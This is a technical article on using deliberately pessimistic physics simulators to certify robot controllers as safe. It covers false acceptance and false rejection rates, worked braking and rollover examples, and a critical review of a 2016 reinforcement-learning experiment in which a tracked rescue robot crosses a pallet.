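# Cautious Physics-Based Simulators as Safety Certifiers for Controllers

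## How a simulator judges a controller, and the two errors it can make

A cautious simulator is a deliberately pessimistic physics-based model of a machine, on which engineers test a controller before running it on real hardware. The simulator may reject controllers that would have been safe, but it must never pass one that is unsafe. The idea comes from robotics and control engineering, where an untested program can wreck an expensive machine or injure a bystander within a second or two. It matters most when a learning algorithm produces the controllers, because the algorithm can propose thousands of candidates and nobody has the time, or usually the ability, to tell whether each one is dangerous by reading it.

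A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does. In a small delivery vehicle, the policy might use the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle to set the brake pressure. A rollout is one complete run of a policy. A simulator computes rollouts without running the machine. It starts from equations of motion and numbers such as masses, friction coefficients and force limits, and works out step by step what would happen. A physical prior is knowledge that engineers build into a model before fitting it to data. A data-driven model is fitted to recorded behaviour and contains few or no physical equations.

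No simulator reproduces its machine exactly, and the difference between its predictions and the real system's behavior is called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers can close part of this gap by careful measurement, for instance by correcting a wrong joint limit in the model. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, describes the dynamic part as harder to eliminate, since current simulation engines only partly capture actuator delays, play in gears, friction, contact and deforming materials. Many simulators also simplify contact and take coarse time steps to save computing, so a motion can look right and still be physically wrong. The gap can also lie in the definition of success. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a simulator counts a robot's insertion of a part as successful because the part reached the right depth, although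 it would not hold in a real fixture.

### The simulator as a classifier

Certifying a policy here means declaring it safe enough to run in the real world, without implying legal approval. For this purpose, an engineer can ignore most of what a simulator computes and keep a single yes or no. A policy is usually defined as safe if no rollout under the intended conditions ends in a forbidden event, such as a collision or a fall. The simulator then classifies policies as safe or unsafe, and either verdict can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

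| | Policy is safe in reality | Policy is unsafe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Simulator rejects it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

(Papers on the subject also speak of false positives and false negatives, but some authors take "positive" to mean "safe" and others "danger found", so the same phrase can stand for opposite errors.)

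Write $S(\pi)=1$ if policy $\pi$ is safe in reality and $\hat S(\pi)=1$ if the simulator passes it. The simulator is cautious if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\hat S(\pi)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; S(\pi)=1.$$

*Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) stated the requirement in this form for an experiment with a tracked rescue robot, and explicitly allowed the opposite error.

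A simulator that rejects every policy meets this definition, because it never passes an unsafe one. Caution alone is therefore little evidence that a simulator is useful. Anyone who claims caution should also report the false-rejection rate, which is the share of truly safe policies that the simulator rejects. That rate depends on which policies people test, whereas the definition of caution covers every policy.

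Common measures of simulator quality do not separate the two errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes one such measure, the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient. Researchers run a set of policies both in the simulator and on the real system and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, where a value near 1 counts as good. But if a simulator makes every vehicle stop two metres earlier than it would in reality, the correlation between simulated and real stopping points is exactly 1, and the simulator still passes every policy that in reality overshoots by less than two metres.

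### Why the two errors carry different weights

A false acceptance sends an unsafe policy to the real machine, where it can destroy the robot or hurt someone. After a false rejection, the learning algorithm draws another candidate, which takes a little computing time. The harm is greater if the simulator wrongly rejects all the best policies, because the machine then ends up with a slower or clumsier policy than it could have had.

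An engineer could in principle assign a loss $C_a$ to a false acceptance and $C_r$ to a false rejection, then minimise the expected loss. Running a policy is then worthwhile only if its probability of being unsafe is below $C_r/(C_a+C_r)$. If wrecking a robot is a million times as bad as discarding a candidate, the threshold is about one in a million. As $C_a$ grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, which gives the cautious requirement. Whether that requirement is right depends on the losses, which can change. If a rescue robot stays outside a collapsed building because its simulator rejected a safe route, the false rejection may also lead to a death.

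Statisticians have a standard way to treat two errors unequally without pricing either. It goes back to papers by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson from 1928 and 1933. As *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the convention, a tester first caps the probability of one error at a chosen level α, usually 0.05, and then looks for a test that keeps the other error small. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, write the version for classifiers as

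$$\min_h R^+(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^-(h)\le\alpha .$$

Here, $h$ is the simulator's rule for passing or rejecting a policy, $R^-$ is the share of unsafe policies that it passes, and $R^+$ is the share of safe policies that it rejects. Rigollet and Tong give a medical example, in which missing a malignant tumour is far worse than flagging a benign one. A cautious simulator is the extreme case in which α is zero.

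Data alone cannot guarantee zero false acceptances. Nobody observes the true error rates, so, as Rigollet and Tong point out, a rule fitted to samples can respect the cap α only with high probability. Their method keeps the error on the sample below a stricter level, $\alpha-\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of unsafe examples and κ grows with the number of basic rules the classifier combines and with the confidence required. For two basic rules, a standard loss function and 95% confidence, κ is about 11.8. With α at 1%, the stricter level then rises above zero only after about 1.4 million unsafe examples. This bound is loose, and a practical method would probably need far fewer, but at α = 0 no number of examples is enough. The guarantee has to come from somewhere else, and the candidate is prior knowledge of the underlying physics. Pecka and colleagues gave much the same reason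 for choosing a physics-based simulator, saying that guarantees are difficult to provide for data-driven models without such knowledge.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who has plenty of data from a source and little from the target that matters. It shows that a classifier can keep one class's error under a cap on the source but exceed the cap on the target if that class is distributed differently in the two. If the simulator is the source and reality is the target, this is the sim-to-real gap in statistical form. A learner can set a stricter cap on the source as a safety margin, but the paper warns that too strict a cap may cause a much larger error of the other kind, which here means more false rejections.

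### A count with 1,000 policies

Suppose a learning algorithm draws 1,000 policies, of which 300 are safe. One simulator correctly judges 90% of the safe policies and 90% of the unsafe ones. A second simulator is cautious and rejects 60% of the safe policies.

| | Wrong 10% of the time each way | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies passed | 270 | 120 |
| Unsafe policies passed | 70 | 0 |
| All policies passed | 340 | 120 |
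| Share of passed policies that are unsafe | 21% | 0% |
| Draws per accepted policy | 2.9 | 8.3 |

The first simulator is more accurate, judging 900 policies correctly to the cautious one's 820, but about one in five of the policies it sends to the robot is unsafe. Unsafe candidates outnumber safe ones, so a small error rate on the large group produces many mistakes. The effect is stronger early in learning, when hardly any candidate works. If only 30 of 1,000 policies are safe, the first simulator passes 27 safe and 97 unsafe ones, so 78% of the policies it passes are unsafe. The cautious simulator passes 12, or about one for every 83 candidates drawn. If a simulated rollout takes a second, the lab waits about a minute and a half for each policy, which most labs would accept.

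The 21% figure for the first simulator assumes that policies are drawn at random. The share of unsafe policies may be well above that when a learning algorithm searches for policies that score well in simulation, because the search tends to favour policies that the simulator overrates. If ten policies are equally good and the simulator errs at random, the top scorer will tend to be one whose performance it overestimated. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias and shows that it makes the simulator systematically overestimate how an optimised policy will perform in its target setting, even if the errors in the simulator's parameters average out to zero. A truly cautious simulator avoids the safety problem because its guarantee holds for every policy, including those that a search has picked for exploiting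 its errors.

### A vehicle that has to stop

A vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle on a level road. The friction coefficient μ between tyres and road is really 0.6, but the engineers know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Under full braking the stopping distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

with $v$ the speed and $g$ = 9.81 m/s². That gives 8.5 m in reality, 12.7 m at μ = 0.4 and 6.4 m at μ = 0.8.

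Each policy in this example brakes fully at some fixed distance from the obstacle. The cautious simulator passes a policy only if the vehicle stops in time at every friction value in the range, which requires braking at least 12.7 m from the obstacle. Policies that brake less than 8.5 m from the obstacle are unsafe, and the simulator correctly rejects them. Policies that brake between 8.5 m and 12.7 m away would stop in time on the real road, but the simulator falsely rejects them. An engineer who used the optimistic friction value of 0.8 would pass a policy that brakes at 7 m, and the real vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s.

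The less the engineers know about the road's friction, the wider the band of false rejections. If candidate policies brake at distances spread evenly from 0 to 20 m, the simulator rejects about 37% of the safe ones. If a test wheel dragged over the road narrows the range of possible friction coefficients to between 0.5 and 0.7, the worst-case stopping distance falls to 10.2 m and the false-rejection rate to about 15%, with no loss of caution.

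All this assumes that friction has a fixed value the engineers don't know. If it instead varies from day to day across the whole range, a policy that brakes at 10 m is safe in dry weather but hits the obstacle in rain, so rejecting it is correct. Anyone counting false rejections must therefore first decide which conditions "in reality" covers.

No single friction value is pessimistic for every manoeuvre. Low friction is the pessimistic choice for braking, but high friction can be the pessimistic choice for turning because it can make a vehicle roll over. According to the National Academies' *Vehicle Dynamics*, part of a study of rollover tests, a rigid vehicle skidding sideways on a smooth road rolls over if the friction coefficient μ exceeds $T/2H$ for long enough, where $T$ is the distance between the left and right wheels and $H$ is the height of the centre of gravity. With less friction,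 the tyres slide before the sideways force is large enough to tip the vehicle. Ordinary cars are well within this limit. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the average $T/2H$ for sport utility vehicles is about 1.2, while the friction coefficient on good dry pavement is around 0.9.

A top-heavy delivery robot with a ratio of 0.7 has no such reserve. Suppose a policy steers it at 10 m/s around a bend with a 13 m radius, which requires a sideways acceleration of 0.78 g. At μ = 0.4 the tyres cannot supply that, so the robot slides wide but stays upright, whereas at μ = 0.8 they grip and it tips over. A simulator that always assumed μ = 0.4 would pass the policy if there were room to slide, which would be a false acceptance on a road with good grip.

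So no single friction value is worst for every policy, and the simulator has to search for each policy's worst case separately. Testing only the two ends of the range may miss the worst case. For example, a crane's load swings most when the cable's length matches the rhythm of the crane's movements, and less when the cable is shorter or longer.

### Ways to make a simulator cautious

Pecka and colleagues recommend, among other methods, running each policy at several parameter values and keeping the worst outcome. Domain randomization instead trains a policy in many copies of a simulator with different physical parameters. It usually rewards good average performance, so a policy can do well and still crash in a few of the copies. The worst-case method assumes that the true parameters lie within the tested range. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*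 (2022) makes this an explicit condition of its theory, the "realizability assumption" that the real environment belongs to the set of simulators.

The condition applies to the simulator's equations as well as the numbers in them, because sweeping a parameter does not make up for a mechanism missing from the model. The rigid-vehicle formula leaves out the suspension and the give in the tyres, and according to the National Academies, a real vehicle can be expected to tip at a sideways acceleration about 15% lower than the formula predicts. In the rigid model, a robot with a ratio of 0.9 never tips at any friction from 0.4 to 0.8. Its real threshold is nearer 0.77, so at a friction of 0.8 the robot can roll over even though the simulator tried every friction value in the range.

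Pecka and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the simulator's inputs and outputs, so that the policy has to cope with imperfect sensors and imprecise motors. This assumes that the artificial noise is of the same kind as the real disturbance and at least as severe. Random jitter around the true value, for example, does not reproduce the error of a sensor that always reads 5 cm too far. Sampling can also miss failures: if each noisy run has a 1% chance of ending in a crash, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent runs include no crash.

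Engineers can also keep the dynamics unchanged and enlarge the obstacles, or tighten limits on speed and tilt. This takes little effort and is easy to explain, but it assumes a bound on how far the real machine can stray from the simulated one over the whole rollout. Some researchers measure that margin from recorded differences between simulator and robot. In the braking example, a simulator with the middle value, μ = 0.6, gives the same verdicts as the worst-case one if the engineers move the obstacle 4.2 m closer. At 15 m/s the same uncertainty about friction requires 9.6 m, so a margin tuned at low speed is too small to be cautious when the vehicle drives faster.

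The most thorough method computes sets of outcomes instead of single rollouts. A reachable set contains every state a system can reach from a given start under the allowed controls and disturbances. For the braking vehicle, the set of possible stopping points runs from 6.4 m to 12.7 m. Exact sets are rarely computable for complicated systems, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every true outcome and possibly some that cannot happen. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reduces the safety check to geometry, where the system is safe if the over-approximated set does not touch any unsafe region. Unlike a check of individual rollouts, this method cannot miss an unsafe outcome that falls between samples. It can, however, falsely reject a safe controller when the set includes unsafe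 outcomes that cannot happen.

This proof about the model applies to the machine only if the model's reachable set contains the machine's at every time step, a property called reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this property as necessary and sufficient for the transfer of safety, but says that nobody can prove it in general for a real system. Engineers can only check that the model encloses the measurements they have. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, did this for two robot arms that touch objects by adding just enough uncertainty to a simple model to enclose all the recorded behaviour. Behaviour that never occurred in the recordings can still fall outside the model's reachable set.

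### Why false rejections stay hidden

If a simulator passes an unsafe policy, the robot runs it and the damage eventually shows. If it rejects a safe policy, the policy never runs, so there is no record that it would have worked. I expect a simulator's safety margins to widen over the years as a result, because accidents give people a reason to widen them, but nobody sees the mistaken rejections that would justify narrowing them.

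Evidence about false acceptances accumulates as passed policies are run. If all 120 policies that the cautious simulator passed run without harm, that is some evidence that the simulator is cautious, but it is weaker than it looks. Even if one passed policy in forty were unsafe and showed it at once, 120 clean runs would still happen about 5% of the time. These runs also give no information about the 180 safe policies that the simulator rejected.

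In learning theory, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) model this situation in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Their learner accepts or rejects items one by one and gets feedback only on those it accepts, like someone who can tell whether an apple is good only by biting into it. They count false acceptances separately from false rejections and give a strategy for trading one against the other. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a problem learnable if mistakes grow more slowly than the number of items, in the simplest case where some rule available to the learner is always right. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose which apple to try next, which is closer to a search for policies. Depending on the problem, the number of mistakes then stays constant or grows with the number of items, either at most logarithmically, roughly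 as the square root, or in proportion.

Square-root growth means something like 100 mistakes in 10,000 apples, which a greengrocer can tolerate but a laboratory with one robot can't if some of the mistakes are false acceptances. The laboratory also can't use the usual remedy for one-sided feedback, which is to test some of the rejected items anyway. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues that randomly picks some of the apples it predicts to be bad and tastes them to check the prediction. For a cautious simulator, this would mean running rejected policies on the real robot. In the count above, 700 of the 880 policies the simulator rejects are unsafe, so each such run would have about an 80% chance of using an unsafe policy.

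That leaves indirect estimates of the false-rejection rate. Engineers can run rejected policies where failure does little damage, at low speed or on a tether, though a policy that is safe at low speed may not be safe at full speed. They can also test the rejected policies in a slower, more detailed simulator and count how many pass. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the detailed simulator, which has its own sim-to-real gap.

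## The tracked rescue robot that was tested in a cautious simulator first

In 2016, Martin Pecka, Vojtěch Šalanský, Karel Zimmermann and Tomáš Svoboda, of the Czech Technical University in Prague, taught a tracked robot to climb over a wooden pallet. It ran only policies that had already passed in a cautious simulator. The robot is a small search-and-rescue vehicle with four flippers, which are short tracked arms that tilt to lift the body onto an obstacle or support it on the way down. An operator can set the flippers by hand, but Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (2016) that controlling so many joints takes attention needed for the rescue itself.

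The team wanted the robot to learn the flipper movements by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries policies, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and shifts towards the policies that earn more. During an attempt, a wrong flipper angle can leave the robot stuck against the obstacle, tip it over or drop it onto its sensors. Common learning algorithms assume that somebody can restart the system after such a failure. *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 proposal for Pecka's doctoral thesis, points out that this assumption fails in the field, where nobody can simply replace an expensive robot.

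### Why the team gave up the learned model

The team started from Contextual REPS (relative entropy policy search), a method that tries a batch of variations on a policy and shifts towards the better ones. It needs too many trials to run directly on a robot, so Kupcsik and colleagues had built a version called GPREPS, which fits a Gaussian process to the robot's recorded behaviour. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. GPREPS evaluates policies on this model, so it needs fewer runs on the real robot.

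The model is accurate only near behaviour that the robot has already shown, so someone has to run untested policies, some of them close to toppling the robot, before the model predicts toppling well. Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues later made this argument about driving over rough terrain in *Data-driven Policy Transfer with Imprecise Perception Simulation* (2018), writing that learning a motion model from real trajectories endangers the robot and takes a prohibitive number of trajectories.

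The team replaced the Gaussian process with a physics-based simulator and required the simulator to be cautious. The reason they gave in 2016 was that it is difficult to guarantee anything about a model that contains no physics, and they cited Ross and Bagnell (2012) and Akametalu and colleagues (2014) on this point.

A Gaussian process improves with every new recording, but Pecka and colleagues note that its replacement, a physics simulator, is hard to update with new samples. The requirement covers only safety predictions, so a simulator can meet it and still be wrong about how far the robot will travel. The team therefore planned a few final rounds of learning on the real robot to correct the rewards.

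### How Constrained REPS works

The team's algorithm, Constrained REPS, has two levels. A lower-level policy is an ordinary controller defined by a list of numbers ω. The upper-level policy, which the algorithm learns, is a probability distribution over those lists. In each iteration the algorithm draws a batch of lists from the current distribution $q$ and runs each one in the simulator. It records the reward $R$ and whether the run was safe ($S=1$) or unsafe ($S=0$), then computes a new distribution $p$ that makes the better lists more likely.

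The method also allows for a context $s$, some changing property of the surroundings such as the height of the obstacle, which it describes by a set of features $\varphi(s)$. The new distribution is the solution of

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_p \quad & \sum_{s,\omega} p(s,\omega)\,R_{s\omega} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{s,\omega} p(s,\omega)\log\frac{p(s,\omega)}{q(s,\omega)} \le \epsilon, \\
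& \sum_{s,\omega} p(s,\omega)\,(1-C_{s\omega}) \le \delta, \\
& \sum_{s,\omega} p(s,\omega)\,\varphi(s)=\hat\varphi, \qquad \sum_{s,\omega} p(s,\omega)=1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line maximises the expected reward. The sum under it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution $p$ and the old one $q$. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $p$ puts more weight where $q$ had little. Capping it at ε keeps each update small, which makes sense because the batch carries information only about the region it came from.

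The team added the line with δ to Contextual REPS. $C$ is a list of pass-or-fail results, including the simulator's safety result $S$. On its own, the constraint on $S$ caps the share of unsafe policies that the new distribution may produce. The other entries can represent limits such as the largest angle a flipper joint can reach. Exceeding a joint limit rarely endangers the robot, because low-level motor drivers usually stop the movement, but impossible samples slow learning. The last line keeps the average context features at their observed value $\hat\varphi$ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

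Solving this directly would mean finding a separate probability for every rollout in the batch. The method of Lagrange multipliers reduces the unknowns to a handful: η for the KL limit, one γ for each entry in $C$, and θ for the context features. Each sample $i$ then receives the weight

$$
p_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i-\theta^{\top}\varphi(s_i)-\gamma^{\top}(1-C_i)}{\eta}\right).
$$

A small η concentrates the weight on the samples with the highest rewards. The penalty for failing a constraint is γ. Suppose η is 0.1 and an unsafe policy has a reward of 0.8 while a safe one has 0.7. Without a safety constraint, the unsafe policy gets 2.7 times the weight of the safe one. With the constraint and γ at 0.2, it gets 0.37 times. The unsafe policy's weight never reaches zero, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

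To find the multipliers, the algorithm minimises the dual function

$$
g(\eta,\gamma,\theta)=\eta\log\!\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(\frac{R_i-\theta^{\top}\varphi(s_i)-\gamma^{\top}(1-C_i)}{\eta}\right)\right]+\eta\epsilon+\theta^{\top}\hat\varphi+\gamma^{\top}\delta .
$$

This function is convex, so a standard solver can reliably find its minimum. (The paper prints "max" above the dual problem, but its algorithm correctly minimises.) The derivative with respect to the safety multiplier γ is the cap δ minus the weighted share of unsafe samples. If the constraint binds, the solver therefore raises γ until that share equals δ.

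The engineer thus sets the tolerated share of unsafe policies, and the algorithm computes the penalty. Adaptive Traversability, an earlier method for the same kind of robot, combined safety and performance in one weighted sum of rewards and penalties. Pecka and colleagues object that nobody knows how to choose such weights, and add that a separate safety constraint can be reused for other tasks.

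In the last step, the algorithm turns the weighted samples into a new upper-level policy. It can fit a normal distribution to them, or draw from the weighted samples themselves by importance sampling. The normal distribution works poorly if the safe policies form two clusters with unsafe ones in between, because its single peak then falls among the unsafe policies.

### Two meanings of δ

The equations use δ as a cap on the expected share of unsafe policies, but the text describes it as a threshold that expected safety must exceed. In a one-dimensional toy example, the team set δ to 0.6, called it a lower bound on safety and reported an average safety of 0.6064. In the printed equation, a δ of 0.6 would allow up to 60% of policies to be unsafe.

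In the robot experiments, the team's usual threshold of 0.8 must mean that at least 80% of policies should be safe, which is δ = 0.2 in the equation. They switched the constraint off by setting the threshold to 0.0, which works only if the threshold is a minimum for the share of safe policies. If it were a maximum for the share of unsafe policies, 0.0 would be the strictest possible setting.

The toy example also shows how the KL limit and the safety constraint can conflict. The team drew 1,000 samples from a normal distribution with mean and variance both 0.3, put the highest reward at ω = 0 and counted only values above 0.5 as safe. On average, about 36% of such samples are safe. Raising that share to 60% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.12, which exceeds the team's limit of 0.1. A batch with 38% safe samples could just meet both requirements, but the probability of drawing such a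 batch is a little under one in ten.

### A constraint in the search and a veto before each run

A search that exactly meets its threshold of 0.8 still produces one unsafe policy in five, far too many for a laboratory with one robot. Pecka and colleagues therefore used the simulator again to screen policies before each real run. They drew policies one at a time from the upper-level distribution, tested each in the simulator until ten had passed, and ran only those ten on the robot.

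In the first role, the simulator steers the search towards regions with many safe policies. In the second, it vetoes individual policies, and only this veto certifies a policy as safe. When their searches missed the safety threshold, the team argued that, because of the veto, they would probably just have to draw more policies before finding a safe one, and that the miss did not mean the robot could be damaged. Getting ten accepted policies takes about 12 or 13 draws at a mean safety of 0.8, compared with 25 at 0.4.

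The argument holds only if the simulator never passes an unsafe policy. If it passes every safe policy and 2% of the unsafe ones, about one in 200 of the policies that reach the robot is unsafe when 80% of the policies drawn are safe, and about one in 22 when only 30% are.

The safety constraint also has no effect once learning moves to the real robot. Every policy in a real batch has passed the veto, so every sample has $S=1$ and the safety term doesn't change the weights. From then on, the KL limit keeps the new distribution close to the old one, and the veto has to reject any unsafe policies drawn from it.

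### Crossing the pallet

The obstacle was a standard EUR 1 wooden pallet. The robot started in front of it and drove forward at constant speed, and the run ended after 30 seconds. The policy received two measurements: the pitch of the robot's body and the height of the terrain about 20 cm ahead, which came from a map the robot built from laser scans. The policy controlled the front and rear pairs of flippers separately. Each pair's target angle was a linear function of the two measurements plus a constant, so six numbers defined a policy, three for each pair. The team kept the context fixed at zero.

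The reward was the distance travelled in 30 seconds. A poor policy left the robot stuck in front of the pallet, and a better one reduced slipping and strain on the motors. The simulator marked a run as unsafe if the robot toppled or hit the ground or the obstacle hard (measured by deceleration), or if a delicate part of the robot, such as a sensor, struck something.

The simulator used the Open Dynamics Engine, software designed for fast, approximate physics, and represented the robot's shape with boxes and cylinders. The team modeled the tracks' motion with a method commonly used for conveyor belts. Each search took 10 to 30 iterations of about 150 rollouts. The paper reports about 2,000 rollouts in total, or about 13 iterations, but the search that the team continued on the real robot ran for 29 iterations in simulation, or about 4,350 rollouts at the same rate.

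The team plotted eight searches, six with the safety constraint and two without. The constrained searches reached high rewards within about ten iterations and then maintained them while searching for safer controllers, but their mean safety stayed below 0.8 most of the time. Pecka and colleagues attributed this to the complicated shape of the safe region, which a normal distribution represents badly, and the searches that used importance sampling did tend to be safer. The starting point also affected the results. One search that began near a local peak of the safety function gained reward only very slowly while its safety was above 0.8.

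The KL limit alone probably does not explain the misses. With the toy example's limit of 0.1, a search that ignored rewards could raise the safe share from 20% to about 39%, then 62%, then 82%, so three updates would be enough. The paper does not give the limit for the robot searches, but 30 iterations would be enough even with a much tighter one.

One of the best policies from simulation was then transferred to the robot for two further iterations of ten runs each. The mean reward was 0.80 ± 0.01 in simulation, 0.73 ± 0.10 in the first real batch, and 0.85 ± 0.05 in the second. The paper does not define the figures after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations across ten runs, the improvement between the two real batches is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be luck. If they are standard errors, the improvement is only about one standard error and could easily be due to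 chance.

The team also compared their policy with the one from Adaptive Traversability, an existing baseline trained on a large set of hand-labelled data. Over ten runs with each policy, the distributions of pitch angles were essentially the same, and the team concluded from the accelerations that their policy was no more dangerous. This is a good result for a method that needed no labelled data, but it is weak evidence about the simulator, because two policies can have similar pitch and acceleration over ten runs and still differ in how often they do something rare and destructive.

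### Was the simulator cautious?

Pecka and colleagues assumed that their simulator was cautious and never measured whether it was. They estimated weights, centres of mass, inertia and friction by hand, partly from the robot's design drawings, and wrote that the simulator can be assumed cautious if these estimates are precise enough. But precision is not enough, because even a very accurate simulator with no deliberate margin errs in both directions near the boundary between safe and unsafe policies, and some of those errors are false acceptances. The team prescribed the worst-case method for influential parameters that are not well known, but they do not report which parameters, if any, they varied this way for the pallet.

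The real runs cannot make up for the missing measurement. The authors describe the learning process as safe, which implies that none of the 20 real learning runs damaged the robot. But at 95% confidence, 20 runs without damage are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. That bound also assumes the runs were independent, and these used similar policies on one robot and one kind of obstacle. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without damage, or two and a half hours of driving at 30 seconds each, plus the time to put the robot back at the start.

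The rewards give some evidence about the simulator's physics. The real robot earned 0.73 where the simulator had predicted 0.80, so the simulated robot travelled further than the real one. The requirement does not cover distance, so this does not violate it. But the same contact forces determine both how far the robot travels and how hard it lands, so the error in distance is some reason to doubt the simulator's predictions about landings.

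A year later, in *Fast Simulation of Vehicles with Non-deformable Tracks* (Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda, 2017), the group assessed the track model they had used. They found only two robot simulators that came with a tracked vehicle, and judged that neither was both fast and plausible on difficult terrain. Simulating a belt as a chain of small plates is slow and can be unstable. Replacing the track with a row of wheels is fast, but the model suddenly stops when the edge of a pallet touches the track where two neighbouring wheels meet.

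The group's own model simulates the track without a moving belt. In an ordinary contact, simulated friction drives the sliding speed between two surfaces toward zero. The model replaces that zero with the speed of the track, so friction pushes the robot along as a running belt would. The researchers drove a real robot over a pallet for 30 seconds and added up each model's position errors, sampled ten times a second.

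| Track model | Summed position error on the pallet (m) | Computing time for all test scenarios (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving contact surface (the group's own) | 50 ± 3 | 39 |
| Four wheels per track | 117 ± 76 | 48 |
| Eight wheels per track | 158 ± 47 | 82 |
| 2 cm plates with grousers | 78 ± 1 | 2,241 |
| No friction, pushed by a virtual force | 45 ± 3 | 33 |

The group's model was off by about 17 cm on average after the researchers tuned its parameters on the test scenarios, which is good for a fast model. However, the model with the lowest error had no friction and used an invisible force to push the robot over the pallet. A model can evidently reproduce the path well with unrealistic forces, but two of the three unsafe events in the 2016 experiment, hard impacts and toppling, depend on forces. None of the 2017 tests compared simulated and real impacts.

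The model also cannot represent grousers, the ridges that help a track grip. In the chain-of-plates simulations, a robot without grousers often failed to climb the pallet, and the researchers expected the same of a real belt without them. To compensate, they raised the friction coefficient, which they say had proved useful in the 2016 work. But they made that adjustment for realism, and nobody showed that it was pessimistic. Extra grip helps the simulated robot climb, so the simulator could pass a policy under which the real robot slips back off the edge.

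The safety verdict was based on a trajectory, but the same policy can fail in one run and succeed in the next. Parts of the contact search and equation solver in the group's simulator are random, so Pecka and colleagues got slightly different outcomes each time they ran the same policy. A policy that topples the simulated robot in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single check. Repeating the check would make such a policy less likely to pass, but the 2016 paper does not report how many runs the veto used.

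Later descriptions claim more than this evidence supports. The English abstract of Šalanský's doctoral thesis, *Robot Learning and Perception in Sensory Deprived Environment*, says that the constrained search prevents damage to the robot, and the Czech abstract refers to safety guarantees for the trajectory during learning. Such a guarantee would require someone to have shown that the simulator is cautious.

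The method also requires more preparation than trial-and-error learning usually does. Pecka's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Bezpečné autonomní posilované učení* (Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning), describes reinforcement learning as needing only a reward function and some number of rollouts. The pallet experiment also needed a hand-built physical model of the robot, a list of forbidden events and an obstacle of known shape. The shape of rubble is not known in advance, and the 2016 thesis proposal warns that a precise model of the system is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain from sensor data in an unknown environment. A robot in a collapsed building would have to build the simulator's terrain from its own laser scans, and any error in that map could cause a false acceptance.

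### What the simulator rejected

Without the safety constraint, the two searches quickly found policies that the simulator marked unsafe. Mean safety fell almost to zero because the robot crossed faster but hit the ground too hard. One of these searches reached a higher reward than any of the constrained ones. Pecka and colleagues took this to suggest that the best policies are unsafe and that the algorithm correctly avoids them. They also concluded that a cautious simulator can be designed to leave the robot enough freedom to reach the best safe rewards.

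Both statements rely on the simulator's own assessments. The simulator was right to reject the fast policies if they really would have damaged the robot, but if some would have landed within the robot's tolerance, the team lost its best policies. The paper reports no real trials of rejected policies, so nobody can tell which happened or count the false rejections. At least one useful policy passed the cautious simulator, since the robot crossed the pallet, but a better one may have been wrongly rejected.

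Lowering the robot gently onto a force sensor, or dropping a dummy of the same weight, would have shown whether the simulator's limit on impacts was stricter than the hardware required. Neither test would have settled every case, because a rejected policy may also make the robot topple or scrape a sensor, but the team attributed the unconstrained searches' low safety to hard landings.

The group had already looked for a way to recover safe states that a cautious simulator wrongly rejects. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments*, Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda (2015) built a safety function in two stages. A cautious simulator, possibly together with examples labelled by hand, first supplied a core of states that counted as safe. The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest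 possible margin, to extend the function to safe states the simulator had missed. They used a Neyman-Pearson version, which caps one of the two types of error.

The second stage directly addresses the simulator's overcaution, but it gives up part of the reason for using a physical simulator. Physics supports a safe verdict only inside the core. Elsewhere, the classifier relies on resemblance to known examples, and it can extend the safe region across a real hazard for which it has no example. If the training data only cover slopes up to 25 degrees, and the robot copes with all of them, the classifier can't learn from the data alone that the robot tips over at 28. Capping false acceptances can make such errors rarer, but the combined classifier is no longer strictly cautious. The 2016 method had no second stage and used only the simulator for its veto.

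### The same kind of robot two years later

By 2018 the group had moved to a harder task, in which a policy controlled all four flippers independently on pallets and stairs. They again used their own track model, which they described as a good approximation but "not a perfect simulation of the real world". This time they concentrated on the robot's perception. The simulated map of the ground around the robot was complete and noise-free, whereas the real map, built from laser scans, had noise and holes. Pecka and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks to convert simulated maps into realistic ones and back, and then trained the policy on the converted maps.

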